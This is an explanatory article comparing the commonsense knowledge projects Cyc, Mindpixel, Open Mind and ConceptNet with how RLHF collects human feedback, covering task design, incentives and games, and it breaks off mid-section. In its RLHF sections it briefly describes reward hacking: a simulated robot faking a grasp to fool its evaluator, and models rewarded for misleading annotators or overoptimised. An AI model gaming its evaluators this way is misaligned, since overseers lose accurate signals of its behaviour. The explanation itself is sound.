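# Crowdsourced Commonsense Knowledge Projects and the Collection of Human Feedback for AI

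## The four projects and how training on human feedback works

Commonsense knowledge is what people assume nearly everyone knows and therefore seldom say, such as that people sleep at night, that a dropped cup falls, and that shoppers pay for their groceries. Between 1984 and the 2010s, several projects tried to give computers this knowledge by having people supply it one statement at a time. Cyc paid specialists to write the statements in formal logic. Mindpixel and Open Mind Common Sense accepted statements from anyone with a web browser, and ConceptNet turned Open Mind's sentences into a network that other programs could search.

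Since 2017 AI developers have collected human answers on a large scale to train AI systems. They show people a system's outputs, ask which is better, and train the system on the replies. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Unlike the older projects, which gathered what people know about the world, RLHF gathers what people think of a machine's behaviour. Both kinds of project have to choose the questions, find people to answer them, catch careless answers and decide what to do when honest people disagree.

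### Why common sense looked like a problem of scale

Doug Lenat, the computer scientist who founded Cyc, said in a Wired interview, *CYC-O* (1994), that around 1983 almost every subfield of AI was hitting "the same brick wall". Programs could do well in a narrow specialty but still lack what any child knows.

In one of Lenat's examples, "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" refers to the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators, though the grammar is the same. Readers understand both sentences by using knowledge that programs lacked, about how police and demonstrators tend to behave. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, argued that word statistics could not settle such cases, and that AI was caught in a circle because a program needed common sense to read, but reading was the obvious way to acquire it. His solution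 was to write the first million axioms (general statements to reason from) by hand, after which the program would know enough to learn the rest from text, beginning in the mid-1990s. He and his colleague Mary Shepherd started in 1984, by his own account "knowing we had little chance of success".

The second reason to ask people instead of mining books was that speakers leave out the obvious, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed. Havasi, Speer and Alonso apply his point to common sense in *ConceptNet 3*, where they note that someone who says "I bought groceries" does not mention paying for them. Push Singh, who led Open Mind, pointed out in Discover's *Common Sense on a Chip* that most animals move faster forwards than backwards, but that it would never occur to anyone to say so.

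Each missing item is trivial, but there are many of them. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a person who sees their daughter take her first step. To deduce that the person is smiling, a program needs six rules, including that a daughter is one of a person's children, that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, and that happy people smile.

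Nobody knew how many such rules ordinary life requires. Lenat's original target was a million axioms, but by 2023 he was writing of tens of millions. Singh also gave tens of millions, in lecture slides from 2005, and Chris McKinstry, the founder of Mindpixel, guessed about a billion. These were rough guesses, differing by as much as a factor of a thousand, but they all assumed that each item is easy to supply and that the main obstacle is the labour of collecting so many. Singh (2002) built on this view in *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge*, arguing that every ordinary person already has the knowledge that machines lack and that the web had just put millions of those people within reach.

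Part of this reasoning no longer holds, because large language models, which learn by predicting the next word across enormous quantities of text, now handle sentences like the one about the police without hand-written axioms. Text evidently carries much unstated knowledge indirectly, in what people go on to say and do. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus still found ChatGPT failing to work out whether Romeo dies during *Romeo and Juliet*, but such mistakes have since become rare. No such model existed in 1984, so collecting knowledge by hand was a reasonable bet.

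### Cyc, Mindpixel, Open Mind and ConceptNet

Lenat founded Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and the project became a company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994. Its specialists write each assertion (a statement in the knowledge base) in a logical language and file it under a microtheory, a named context in which it holds. In 1995 Lenat reported roughly a million axioms covering about 100,000 concepts, which had taken 100 person-years of work. By July 2023 Cyc had tens of millions of assertions and had taken 2,000 person-years. The blog post *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes a tally by the essayist Yuxi Liu of about 30 million assertions at a cost of $200 million, or nearly $7 each.

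Cyc never had a clear ending. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat spoke of its "doneness" while a company called Lucid was setting out to sell the system to hospitals and banks. Cycorp continued after Lenat died in 2023, and its website offers Cyc for uses such as hospital operations and supply chains. In Liu's judgment, Cyc never reached the point where it would begin to learn for itself. The software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram was kinder. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), he calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", while admitting in the same sentence that he never managed to use it.

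McKinstry, a Canadian programmer who worked as a telescope operator in Chile, opened Mindpixel to the public in July 2000. Contributors typed in statements or yes-or-no questions and judged one another's entries, and the share of people who answered "true" became the item's truth value. McKinstry meant to train a neural network on the results until it answered as a person would, and he promised contributors shares in the company that was to own it. The collection had 1.4 million items in January 2004. In *Like Minds*, Kushner (2008) gives about 1.5 million submissions over the project's whole life and quotes McKinstry's figure of nearly fifty thousand participants. McKinstry thought he needed a billion items. In September 2005 Mindpixel lost the free server it ran on.

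Open Mind Common Sense began almost simultaneously. Singh, at the MIT Media Lab, announced the site on 7 September 2000 in a mailing-list message, Singh (2000), in *Open Mind Commonsense Corpus*; the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the Stanford researcher David Stork were among its backers. Another co-founder, Catherine Havasi, puts the start of the work in 1999. Volunteers with no training entered everyday facts in plain English, either freely or by completing a template, a sentence with a blank in it. The counts grew quickly and then slowly:

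- In 2002 Singh reported about 400,000 items from about 8,000 people.
- By the winter of 2004 the collection held over 725,000 assertions from more than 15,000 people, according to Lieberman, Liu and colleagues, in *Beating Common Sense into Interactive Applications*.
- The English collection eventually passed a million sentences, by the count of Havasi, in *Open Mind Common Sense*, an undated page which adds that the team no longer actively collects from the public.

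An encyclopedia article copied at doc.surf's *open mind common sense* gives 2016 as the project's last active year.

Unlike the other three projects, ConceptNet has no contributors of its own. Its first builders, Hugo Liu and Singh, wrote software that matched Open Mind's sentences against set patterns. For example, it turned "a pen is used for writing" into a link labelled UsedFor between two concepts. Liu and Singh (2004), in *ConceptNet*, reported 1.6 million assertions drawn from 700,000 sentences. Later versions added other material, including dictionaries, online games and OpenCyc, a part of Cyc that Cycorp had released to the public. The network therefore came to include some of Lenat's hand-written logic alongside the volunteers' sentences. ConceptNet's *An open, multilingual knowledge graph* offers the data for free and names a company, Luminoso Technologies, as the developer. By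 2020 the work was mostly upkeep, and the release described in *ConceptNet 5.8* (Speer, 2020) made maintenance easier and made a few small changes to the data.

These totals are a poor way to rank the projects because the units differ too much. Lenat called the exact number of assertions a red herring, with good reason. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations in 1995. One general rule, that two occupations are usually unrelated unless one is a special case of the other, saved Cyc's writers from writing about a million separate rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons". Cyc's specialists looked for the most general statement that still held, while Open Mind took what people typed, including repeats, and had little means of compressing it.

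McKinstry and Singh both died early in 2006. Mindpixel ended with McKinstry's death, since he had been rewriting the software for a new server and had no organisation behind him. Singh, who led Open Mind, had been about to join the MIT faculty, but his colleagues remained, as did a laboratory and data that anyone could download. Havasi and Robyn Speer carried the project on, and most of ConceptNet's development came after Singh's death.

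### How RLHF works

After its initial training on text, a language model can continue almost any passage plausibly, but a plausible continuation of a question may be an answer, another question, a joke or a confident mistake. Developers want the helpful answer but cannot write a rule that picks it out. However, people can usually say which of two answers they prefer when they see both, and RLHF uses that ability. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described the modern form of the method in 2017, using simulated robots and video games, and developers later applied it to language models.

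Suppose somebody asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. The procedure begins by sampling outputs, which means having the model answer the question twice. The answers differ because the model picks each word partly at random. One answer is to blot the stain and rinse it in cold water, and the other is to use bleach and a hot wash.

An annotator, a person who writes, compares or rates AI outputs to produce training data, then reads both answers and records which is better, producing a preference comparison. The annotator does not need to explain the choice or be able to write a good answer unaided. Developers collect thousands of these comparisons, covering as wide a range of requests as they can.

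Developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a numerical score. At first the scores are meaningless. Whenever the bleach answer scores higher than the cold-water answer, the training procedure adjusts the reward model slightly to raise the cold-water answer's score relative to the other. After many thousands of adjustments, the model tends to give higher scores to the answers people would have chosen, including answers to requests that no annotator saw. Only the difference between two scores is meaningful. It represents how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other.

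The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model answers many new requests, the reward model scores each answer, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. This requires far more judgments than people could supply, which is why a reward model is used. However, the reward model only approximates people's judgments. If it scores long or confident answers too highly, training will produce long and confident answers. If training goes too far, the score keeps rising while people's actual satisfaction falls, a failure called overoptimisation. Developers usually guard against this by penalising the language model for drifting too far from its starting version and by asking annotators to compare its newer outputs.

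Developers have since varied this standard process. Some methods drop the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. In others, an AI model does part of the comparing, guided by written principles. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming tasks, where a computer can check the answer without relying on human preferences.

### RLHF as value learning

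Value learning means having an AI system infer what people want from evidence about them, instead of from rules written in advance. RLHF fits this definition because the comparisons are the evidence and fitting the reward model is the inference. Developers do give annotators written guidelines on what to count as better, so rules influence the system indirectly, but nobody programs those guidelines into it.

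A reward model predicts how particular people, following particular instructions, choose between particular answers. An answer that misleads annotators into preferring it is therefore rewarded just as a helpful one is. Standard RLHF allows for random errors in annotators' choices, but not for mistakes that most annotators share. A more ambitious kind of value learning would treat people's choices as fallible evidence of what they care about and correct for their predictable mistakes.

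Even so, RLHF differs in kind from storing facts about what people want, as the older projects did. Singh quotes the sentence "People want to be warm" from Open Mind, and goals, likes and dislikes made up 5.5 percent of that collection in 2002. A program can store the sentence and draw correct conclusions from it without being any more disposed to keep anyone warm. RLHF changes the program's dispositions without storing any such sentence. Lenat and Marcus wanted the opposite for ethics, with principles "explicitly known and inspectable" by everyone whom the AI affects. RLHF doesn't allow that inspection, since each comparison is recorded only as small changes across a very large number of numerical settings. It does, however, allow training on standards that people can apply but cannot state.

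A single contribution was a different thing in each case:

| | Contributor | Unit of data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Paid specialists | An assertion in formal logic, placed in a microtheory | To let a program deduce everyday conclusions |
| Mindpixel | Members of the public, promised shares | A yes-or-no item with a truth value | To train a neural network to answer as a person would |
| Open Mind Common Sense | Unpaid volunteers | A sentence in plain English | To build a free stock of everyday facts for researchers |
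| ConceptNet | Open Mind's volunteers, later also dictionaries, games and other databases | A labelled link between two concepts | To let other programs look up how everyday things relate |
| RLHF | Annotators, usually paid | A comparison of two AI outputs | To make an AI system behave as people prefer |

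## What contributors were asked to do

Open Mind's collection includes the sentence "People do not like being repeatedly interrupted". Every adult knows this, but a volunteer asked to type common sense into an empty box would probably not think of it. Speakers leave out what their listeners already know, and Lenat remarked that stating such things to another person would likely be "confusing or insulting". Havasi and colleagues add that people often learn these assumptions long before they can write.

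Agreeing with a statement is much easier than thinking of one. For *Improving the Design of Intelligent Acquisition Interfaces for Collecting World Knowledge*, Chklovski and Gil (2005) timed volunteers on their own website, who took about 20 seconds to enter a new answer and about 10 to judge someone else's. The real gap is probably wider, because volunteers entering answers were already given most of the sentence, and the timings leave out facts that nobody thought of.

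The projects differed in how much work they left to contributors. Cyc's specialists had to think of a fact and then translate it into logic, whereas an RLHF annotator may only have to click on the better of two replies. More people can do a simpler task, but it records less of the knowledge behind their answers.

### Logical formulas in Cyc

CycL, Cyc's logical language, builds statements out of named terms and variables, which begin with a question mark. A short rule in Cycorp's glossary, for example, makes every flightless bird incapable of flying by flapping its wings. A simplified formula for the interruption sentence might look like this (an illustration, with invented terms):

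```
(implies
  (and
    (isa ?PERSON Person)
    (isa ?EVENT RepeatedInterruption)
    (personInterrupted ?EVENT ?PERSON))
  (dislikes ?PERSON ?EVENT))
```

In English, the formula means that a person who is repeatedly interrupted dislikes it. The formula specifies who is interrupted and who dislikes it, and a program can combine it with other rules to deduce, for example, that a caller is unhappy when a receptionist keeps cutting them off.

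Before the formula is usable, the specialist must still define RepeatedInterruption, which means deciding how many interruptions count and whether one person has to make them all. The specialist must also restrict what each term applies to. In *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc*, Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues explain that the relation biologicalMother can only link an animal to a female animal, and that nothing can be its own mother. Such restrictions let Cyc reject the formal equivalent of "Julia gave birth to a prime number".

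The same paper includes the example of Martin Luther burning a papal document in 1520. Its writers had to distinguish the copy he burned from the work itself. Without that distinction, which no human reader would need spelled out, Cyc could have concluded that the work no longer existed.

Rules also have exceptions. For example, a person in a dull meeting may welcome interruptions. Cyc's assertions are therefore true only by default and within a microtheory, and the program weighs arguments for and against a conclusion. Lenat refused to attach numerical probabilities to assertions unless real statistics existed. Nobody knew the right numbers, and he thought the system would become unmanageable if dozens of people invented them for hundreds of thousands of rules. Writers could instead state that one assertion was less likely than another.

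This precision limited who could contribute. Singh considered using CycL for Open Mind but rejected it because he could not expect ordinary visitors to learn a complex formal language and its vast vocabulary.

### Free text and templates in Open Mind

Open Mind's visitors wrote in English, and its designers focused on giving them things to write about. The site had about 25 activities in 2002, and Liu and Singh counted 30 in 2004. Volunteers could describe a photograph, write a story to a given title, list objects that tend to appear together, or caption a short film of a small red ball rolling past a big blue one.

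One activity showed contributors a two-sentence story in which Bob has a cold and goes to the doctor. Responses included "Bob wanted to feel better", "People with colds sneeze" and "The doctor wore a stethoscope around his neck". The story is a good way to collect knowledge that people usually leave unsaid. People rarely volunteer that the sick want to feel better, but they will readily explain why Bob went to the doctor. However, the answers mix general rules with guesses about one imaginary visit, and somebody has to separate the two later.

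Free text could hold the interruption sentence exactly as a person would put it. Other activities used templates, including "A hammer is for ___", "The effect of eating a sandwich is ___" and "People want ___". With the last of these, a volunteer might have written (again an illustration):

> People want **not to be repeatedly interrupted**.

The fact is still there, but it is now stated as a wish instead of a dislike. A volunteer who starts from "People want" is also probably more likely to think of money or food. Singh also worried that templates alone would catch "only a tiny slice" of what people could express, so he kept both kinds of entry. His breakdown of the collection gives this worry some support. He sorted the items with about 90 sentence patterns, many of them from the templates, and about a third of the items fitted none of the patterns.

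Varied contributions were of little use if programs could not read them. Speer (2007), in *Learning Common Sense Knowledge from User Interaction and Principal Component Analysis*, reports that a 2002 evaluation of the original site had already recommended concentrating on templates. The organisers of a sister project in Brazil saw the problems free text was causing and allowed only templates, so they did not have to parse Portuguese.

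The Brazilian site's contributors also agreed with one another more often. In Speer's count, 318 people independently entered the Portuguese for "People sleep when they are tired", while the most repeated English statement, "Hockey is a sport", had 55. Speer suggests that templates caused the difference, which is plausible, since people completing the same half-sentence have fewer options than people writing a whole one. But the Brazilian site differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't establish that templates were the cause.

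A template does not guarantee a clear answer either. Chklovski and Gil examined Open Mind's data and found that the "is for" entries mixed several relations. "Riding a horse is for pleasure" gives a result, "eating breakfast in bed is for sick people" gives the people who do it, and "getting a job is for using your skills" gives an aim. English speakers switch between these meanings without noticing, but a program that treats all three as purposes will wrongly conclude that sick people are the purpose of eating breakfast in bed.

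### Yes-or-no items in Mindpixel

McKinstry wanted items that anyone could answer in a word, such as "Is the sun bigger than my foot?" and "Do people sometimes lie?" He also proposed using them to test machine intelligence. A program guessing at random has about one chance in a million of getting twenty such questions right, so a program that repeatedly did well would have to understand something.

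For the running example, an illustrative item would be "Do people like being repeatedly interrupted?" If 97 people in 100 answered no, its truth value would be 0.03. This is the sort of number that Lenat would not let his writers invent, and Mindpixel could have it because it came from counting answers. (The wording may still shift the count a little, because people lean towards answering yes.)

The format did not let contributors answer "it depends". A truth value of 0.7 could mean that the statement holds for most people, that it holds most of the time, or that three contributors in ten misread it.

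The item also doesn't mark the person, the interruption and the dislike as separate parts, so a program that merely stored the answer would learn nothing about a colleague who keeps breaking into a conversation. Critics likewise pointed out that storing the answer about the sun and the foot doesn't tell a program whether the sun is bigger than an egg yolk. McKinstry was relying on his neural network to generalise from one item to the next. Answering was effortless, but somebody still had to think of each question.

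### From sentences to links in ConceptNet

ConceptNet's builders asked contributors for nothing new, and used pattern-matching software to extract links from existing sentences. The 2004 version of the software had about fifty extraction rules and twenty types of relation. For example, "The effect of [falling off a bike] is [you get hurt]" produced an EffectOf link between the two bracketed phrases. A sentence could yield more than one link, so "A lime is a sour fruit" recorded both that limes are fruits and that they are sour.

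Matching sentences by form alone easily leads to errors. One rule matched "One of the things you do when you" followed by an activity, the word "is" and a step in that activity. In an example Speer gives, the activity was changing a lightbulb and the step was making sure the switch is off. The software split the sentence at the last "is" instead of the first, leaving "off" as the step. In the 2007 version, Speer added a simple parser to check whether each piece could be a phrase of the right kind.

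As an illustration, the interruption sentence would appear in that version as a link with a negative sign:

```
person  --Desires (negative)-->  be interrupted repeatedly
```

The 2004 version kept the negation inside the phrase. For example, one entry lists "not be depressed" as something a person desires. Separating the negation from the phrase let the network record "no" as an answer to a question.

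Open Mind's actual wording would have fared worse. Every 2007 pattern that produces a Desires link contains "want" or "wants", but the sentence uses "like". The closest pattern matches any noun phrase followed by a verb phrase and produces a CapableOf link. If the sentence matched it, the network would record a dislike as an inability. Otherwise the sentence would stay out of the network, as many did. By Speer's figures, a little over 300,000 of more than 700,000 English sentences became links, and the team kept the rest as plain text in case a better parser came along.

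The software also groups phrases that differ only slightly. It removes minor words, reduces the others to their stems and puts the stems in alphabetical order, so that "a bed" and "beds" become one concept. If "be" counts as a minor word, as it usually does, "be interrupted repeatedly" and "interrupt repeatedly" also become one concept, and the network would no longer distinguish someone who is interrupted from someone who interrupts.

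The builders accepted such losses because they wanted a tool for identifying what a text is about, and loose associations are often enough for that. About 1.25 million of the assertions in the 2004 network were generic connections, such as between "wedding dress" and "veil". The other 400,000 or so named a specific relation, such as UsedFor or DesireOf.

### Better questions for volunteers

The original Open Mind site did not use what it had already gathered when it prompted people for more. Chklovski's system Learner did, and Speer brought the idea to a new version of the site, Open Mind Commons. Suppose the collection records that squirrels are small and are mammals but has nothing about fur. The program searches for the concepts that share the most properties with squirrels, finds that many of them have fur, and prompts a volunteer to say whether squirrels do too. When a concept has fewer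 links of some type than similar concepts have, the program instead gives the volunteer a sentence with a blank to fill in, such as "You would find ___ in the ocean".

To extend the example hypothetically, if "person" and "customer" shared many properties but only "person" had the link about interruptions, Commons could ask whether customers want to be interrupted repeatedly. The program generates the question, so the volunteer only has to recognise the answer. Speer later used a more powerful statistical method to generate the guesses, and people in a survey rated 68.9 percent of them generally or occasionally true, compared with 80.8 percent of statements that volunteers had written. But analogy can only fill gaps near existing knowledge, so it would not introduce a subject that nobody had mentioned.

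By 2005 Chklovski and Gil had collected more than 600,000 entries through four systems, and they drew five lessons about design:

1. Word each template so that it collects one relation. "A car has a piece or a part called a(n) ___" is stiff but hard to misread.
2. Guide contributors towards the kind of answer wanted, and tell them how they did. The sample answer "something can be difficult to burn because it is wet" conveys that an adjective belongs in the blank without any grammatical jargon.
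3. Collect complicated facts in steps. Once a volunteer had named a microphone as useful for a videoconference, a follow-up question about what to do with it brought in "turn on", "test" and "adjust".
4. Let software repair simple faults afterwards, such as plurals where the template needs a singular. Even spelling is not quite safe, because "handel", typed for "handle", is also a composer.
5. Have other contributors check what people enter, choosing between "agree", "disagree" and "sort of".

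Feedback for contributors was hard to design. One early scoring scheme gave many points for answers that nobody had entered before, until a volunteer filled in a blank with "I can enter anything I want and you will keep giving me points". The replacement gave the most points for answers that matched an earlier one that still needed confirmation.

A more persistent problem was that careful volunteers did not know how strictly to interpret the question. When asked for a part of a car, they were unsure whether to enter "airbag", which only some cars have, or "piston", which is part of the engine and so only indirectly part of the car. Some contributors interpreted the question very loosely and listed a notebook as part of a waiter. Examples of good answers did not resolve the doubt, since they showed only clear cases and volunteers were unsure about borderline ones. Chklovski and Gil planned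 to add examples of unacceptable and borderline answers. They also found it surprisingly hard to choose the options for checkers, who tended to accept borderline statements, such as that a dial is part of a television set.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and ratings in RLHF

Annotators who train chatbots also begin from a prompt, but the prompt is somebody's request and the answer shows how the chatbot should behave. Sometimes they write that answer themselves, which is called a demonstration. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, had about 40 contractors write demonstrations for OpenAI's InstructGPT. A demonstration gives the system a complete example to imitate, but the annotator has to be able to produce one, a difficulty that contributors to the earlier commonsense projects also faced.

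In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it. One task was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. It is nearly impossible to steer the robot's joints through a backflip by hand or to write an exact formula for a good one. Instead, a person watched pairs of clips, each lasting a second or two, and marked which was better, or marked them as equal or impossible to compare. About 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, were enough to train the robot to do the backflip. The researchers preferred comparisons to absolute scores partly because people found comparisons easier to give on some tasks.

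Recognition has its own weakness, which OpenAI described in *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same research. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the evaluator.

For a chatbot, the interruption sentence could become a choice between two replies, as in this invented example. A user is describing a bad week at work over several messages, and the chatbot has already interrupted twice with questions. In one reply, the chatbot offers brief sympathy and invites the user to go on. In the other, it asks how large the team is, whether the manager put the new deadline in writing and whether the user has thought of leaving.

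Most annotators would presumably pick the first reply. They would be using their knowledge that people dislike repeated interruption, quite possibly without thinking of it. But the record contains only the two replies and the choice. Annotators could make the same choice because they prefer short replies, sympathy, or not discussing resignation. Only many other comparisons, in which those features vary independently, can show which of them mattered.

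Some developers therefore ask for more than a bare choice. Annotators for Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) also marked whether their preferred answer was significantly better, better, slightly better or about the same. Annotators for *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The second reply above could then score well for coherence and badly for helpfulness. However, one annotator's 3 may be another's 2, a problem that comparing two answers side by side largely avoids.

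### Guidelines and rubrics

Like the volunteer wondering about airbags, annotators face unclear cases, such as whether a kind reply with a small mistake is better than a curt but correct one. Ouyang and colleagues published parts of their instructions, which explain what they meant by helpful, truthful and harmless and how to choose when these conflict. For borderline cases, annotators were to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them. The researchers put helpfulness first while collecting training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in their final evaluations.

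By contrast, for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) largely let Anthropic's crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves. Open Mind's designers had faced much the same choice when they decided between free text and templates. Loose instructions allow answers that the designers did not foresee, but they make it harder to know what an answer means.

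A rubric is a list of written criteria for judging an answer, often with points attached. It differs from general guidelines in that the writer can tailor it to a single request. For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues had 262 physicians write criteria for 5,000 health conversations. The result was 48,562 distinct criteria, each worth between minus 10 and plus 10 points, and a language model decided which of them an answer met. For the conversation about the bad week, an illustrative rubric might include:

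- Lets the user finish the account before offering advice (+6)
- Asks several questions before the user has finished (−5)

The criteria again record the reason for the choice. Each is a plain sentence of the sort Open Mind collected, and the grader answers yes or no, as Mindpixel's contributors did. The writer of a criterion can also settle the "sometimes true" question by specifying "several questions" or "any question". The points are closer to the made-up numbers that Lenat distrusted, although they express importance rather than likelihood.

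People who write criteria also have to state the obvious. A physician has to spell out things that a good doctor does without thinking, because an answer cannot lose points under a criterion that nobody wrote. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave most of this work to language models, which drafted the criteria with the help of reference answers. Open Mind Commons had also used software for drafting, but it asked a volunteer about each guess before recording it as a fact.

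## Why people contributed and what they received

Cyc's specialists earned salaries. In March 2005, Cycorp had 54 employees, who owned all of its stock, according to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005). MCC funded the work for the first ten years and asked only for a report once or twice a year. After the company became independent, it had to sell its services. About half of its revenue came from US government agencies and the rest from companies, mostly for software that searched several databases with a single query. These contracts kept Cycorp profitable and free of debt, but Lenat estimated that only about half of the funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

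Cycorp paid its employees, so it could ask them to do more than unpaid volunteers would, including learning CycL. The public projects had to motivate contributors in other ways.

### Volunteers and shareholders

Open Mind did not pay its volunteers. Singh wanted the site to be easy and fun, and he let anyone download the data, so a volunteer's sentences could help any researcher. Bit by Bit's *Motivate participants* calls these two motives personal value and collective value, and notes that many of the more complex volunteer projects rely on both.

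Collective value only motivates people who believe their work is useful. Open Mind's participants complained that they saw no sign of the system using their entries. The second version, Open Mind Commons, addressed this complaint with questions generated by analogy, which showed volunteers that the program had used people's entries.

McKinstry offered Mindpixel's contributors shares in a company. Molloy (2001) posted to a mailing list what appears to be the site's own description of the terms. Contributors would receive 20 shares for each valid item they submitted and one for each valid answer to someone else's item. Anyone who submitted an item also had to answer 20 others, so one submission could earn 40 shares. People who answered inconsistently or maliciously would lose some of their shares. Shareholders would own the database and any products made from it, and would vote on how to spend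 any surplus. In *Chris McKinstry Replies*, a July 2000 Slashdot interview, McKinstry called this a meritocracy in which people who contributed more data would have a stronger voice.

According to the site, the finished project's data entry would be worth more than $250 million. A billion items, each with 20 to 30 answers, would have created 40 to 50 billion shares. If the company had ever been worth $250 million, the 20 shares a contributor earned for an item would have been worth roughly 10 to 13 cents.

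The shares do not seem to have made people work harder, either. Mindpixel's participants averaged about 30 submissions each, while Open Mind's unpaid volunteers had averaged about 50 by 2002. The comparison is rough, because Mindpixel's participants also had to answer other people's questions. But McKinstry also said he had collected about 450,000 items through a simple web form in 1995, five years before he offered shares.

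Paying by the item also encouraged people to submit rubbish, which other contributors then had to judge. A reader commenting on Techdirt's *Donate Your Brain to AI Science* (2000) had given up on Mindpixel soon after starting because wading through the junk was tedious. Another user, commenting on Slashdot's *(Artificial) Mind Meld* (2000), listed items such as "What is the sky?", which has no yes-or-no answer, and "virgins make good sacrifices". Someone who appears to be McKinstry replied, promising filters that would let people see only items above a certain quality.

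### The dispute of 2000

When Singh announced Open Mind in September 2000, Jorn Barger, a blogger who had been mocking McKinstry online for years, asked how it was "any less moronic than Mindpixel". In Kushner's account, Singh replied that Mindpixel was courageous, but he objected to McKinstry running it as a company. He wrote that the shares "will never have any value" and that McKinstry should have made the data public at once.

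McKinstry answered that the database was already public and that he had only ruled out commercial use. He took the remark about the shares as "fightin' words" and suggested a bet on which database would become intelligent first. He also argued that Mindpixel's contributors checked one another's entries, whereas Open Mind had no way to keep out rubbish.

Even so, Wired News reported that same month a plan to connect the two projects' databases so that each project could use what people entered in the other, but the databases were never connected. Stork later explained that the Open Mind team had considered McKinstry fundamentally different from them, and had thought that people would not take part if they were "making some guy in Chile rich".

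Singh was right about the shares. McKinstry found no commercial partners, and by Kushner's account he apparently never intended to keep his promises to the shareholders. Stork's prediction was less accurate. Mindpixel attracted about twice as many submissions as Open Mind, although its yes-or-no questions were quicker to write than most Open Mind contributions. People evidently did not mind contributing to somebody else's company. Ownership mattered more after Mindpixel ended, when its contributors were left with worthless shares.

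### Games that collect facts

Other projects rewarded volume with recognition or prizes, and some contributors exploited this. In *1001 Paraphrases*, Chklovski (2005) describes a man who asked the organisers of a sister site, Open Mind Word Expert, to delete the entries from his account because his little brother had used it to enter a lot of poor data in pursuit of the reward. On another site, contributors learned to press the browser's back button and resubmit a completed form repeatedly. This raised their scores and made the answers look reliable, because the copies agreed with each other.

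Chklovski addressed this by turning the work into a guessing game. The player saw a sentence such as "this can help you" and tried to guess a paraphrase that the system already held. The first guess came without hints. After each wrong guess, the game revealed more words of the hidden answers and offered fewer points. Chklovski wanted wrong guesses, because a sensible one was usually a new paraphrase. The game collected 20,944 entries over 15 months, of which 0.23 percent contained swear words and 0.12 percent were nonsense.

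Verbosity was one of the first "games with a purpose", as researchers call them, to collect commonsense knowledge. One player describes a secret word by completing templates, and the other tries to guess it. Each completed template becomes a candidate fact. Both players want the guess to succeed, so the one describing the word has no reason to give false clues.

*Ready Player One!* (Balayn, He and colleagues, 2022) presents FindItOut, a competitive game based on the board game Guess Who? Two players see the same 8 or 16 cards, each showing a thing such as a teapot or a bird, and each player has one of the cards as a secret. They take turns asking about each other's secret card and turn over the cards that the answers rule out. If a player asks whether the secret card has wings, hears "no" and turns over the bird, the program records that birds have wings and that wings distinguish a bird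 from the cards still standing.

In this design, the answering player has a reason to lie, because a false answer sends the opponent after the wrong card. The researchers therefore showed both players the secret cards at the end, let them report false answers, and discarded the reported turns. They checked meaningful statements about single things and found that 90.6 percent were correct. Their paper's figure for Verbosity is 85 percent.

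Balayn and colleagues also report that FindItOut produced 13.9 facts a minute, compared with 1.25 for Verbosity. But most of those facts are of little use. In the batch behind the 13.9 figure, about two thirds recorded only that some property fails to distinguish one card from another. Positive statements about a single thing, the kind Verbosity collects, made up about 5 percent, or roughly 0.7 a minute. FindItOut also paid its players, so it did not rely on fun alone. They came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research, and received £2.50 a session, equivalent to £7.50 an hour, plus 15 pence for each win.

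In *Validating and Extending Semantic Knowledge Bases using Video Games with a Purpose*, Vannella, Jurgens and colleagues (2014) built two video games and released each in a free and a paid version to test whether pay mattered. In one game, the player shouts a password such as "medicine" and shoots the infected characters, who give unrelated replies. In the other, the player explores towers and collects pictures that match a given idea. The top five players of each paid version won gift cards worth $75 in total, while the best players of the free versions were promised a mention in the paper. The researchers also paid crowdworkers five cents for every ten questions on the same material.

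| | Agreement with expert answers: free game | Paid game | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pictures to ideas | 82.5% | 74.0% | 66.2% |
| Matching words to words | 68.1% | 61.1% | 59.6% |

The free versions produced almost as many judgments as the paid ones, and the judgments were better. None of the free players registered for the promised mention, so most presumably played for enjoyment. The two versions drew on different audiences, which may explain some of the gap. Adding points alone to a task achieved very little. The researchers also released a plain quiz with scores and a leaderboard and advertised it to groups with up to 569,131 members, but only a few people finished a round.

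The crowdworkers' results reflect their incentives. They approved only 16.9 percent of the word pairs that were in fact related. One question in every ten was a check with a known answer, and that answer was always "unrelated", so a worker who answered "unrelated" to everything would pass every check and collect the full fee. On the pictures, crowdworkers agreed with one another more than the players did, but Vannella and colleagues attribute this to bad-faith workers who kept choosing the same wrong answer.

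### Why paying for agreement distorts answers

When nobody knows the right answer in advance, a project can reward people for giving matching answers. In the ESP Game, two strangers label the same picture, and the game accepts a label when both type it. Common Consensus, which collected knowledge about people's goals, scored each answer by how many other players had given it.

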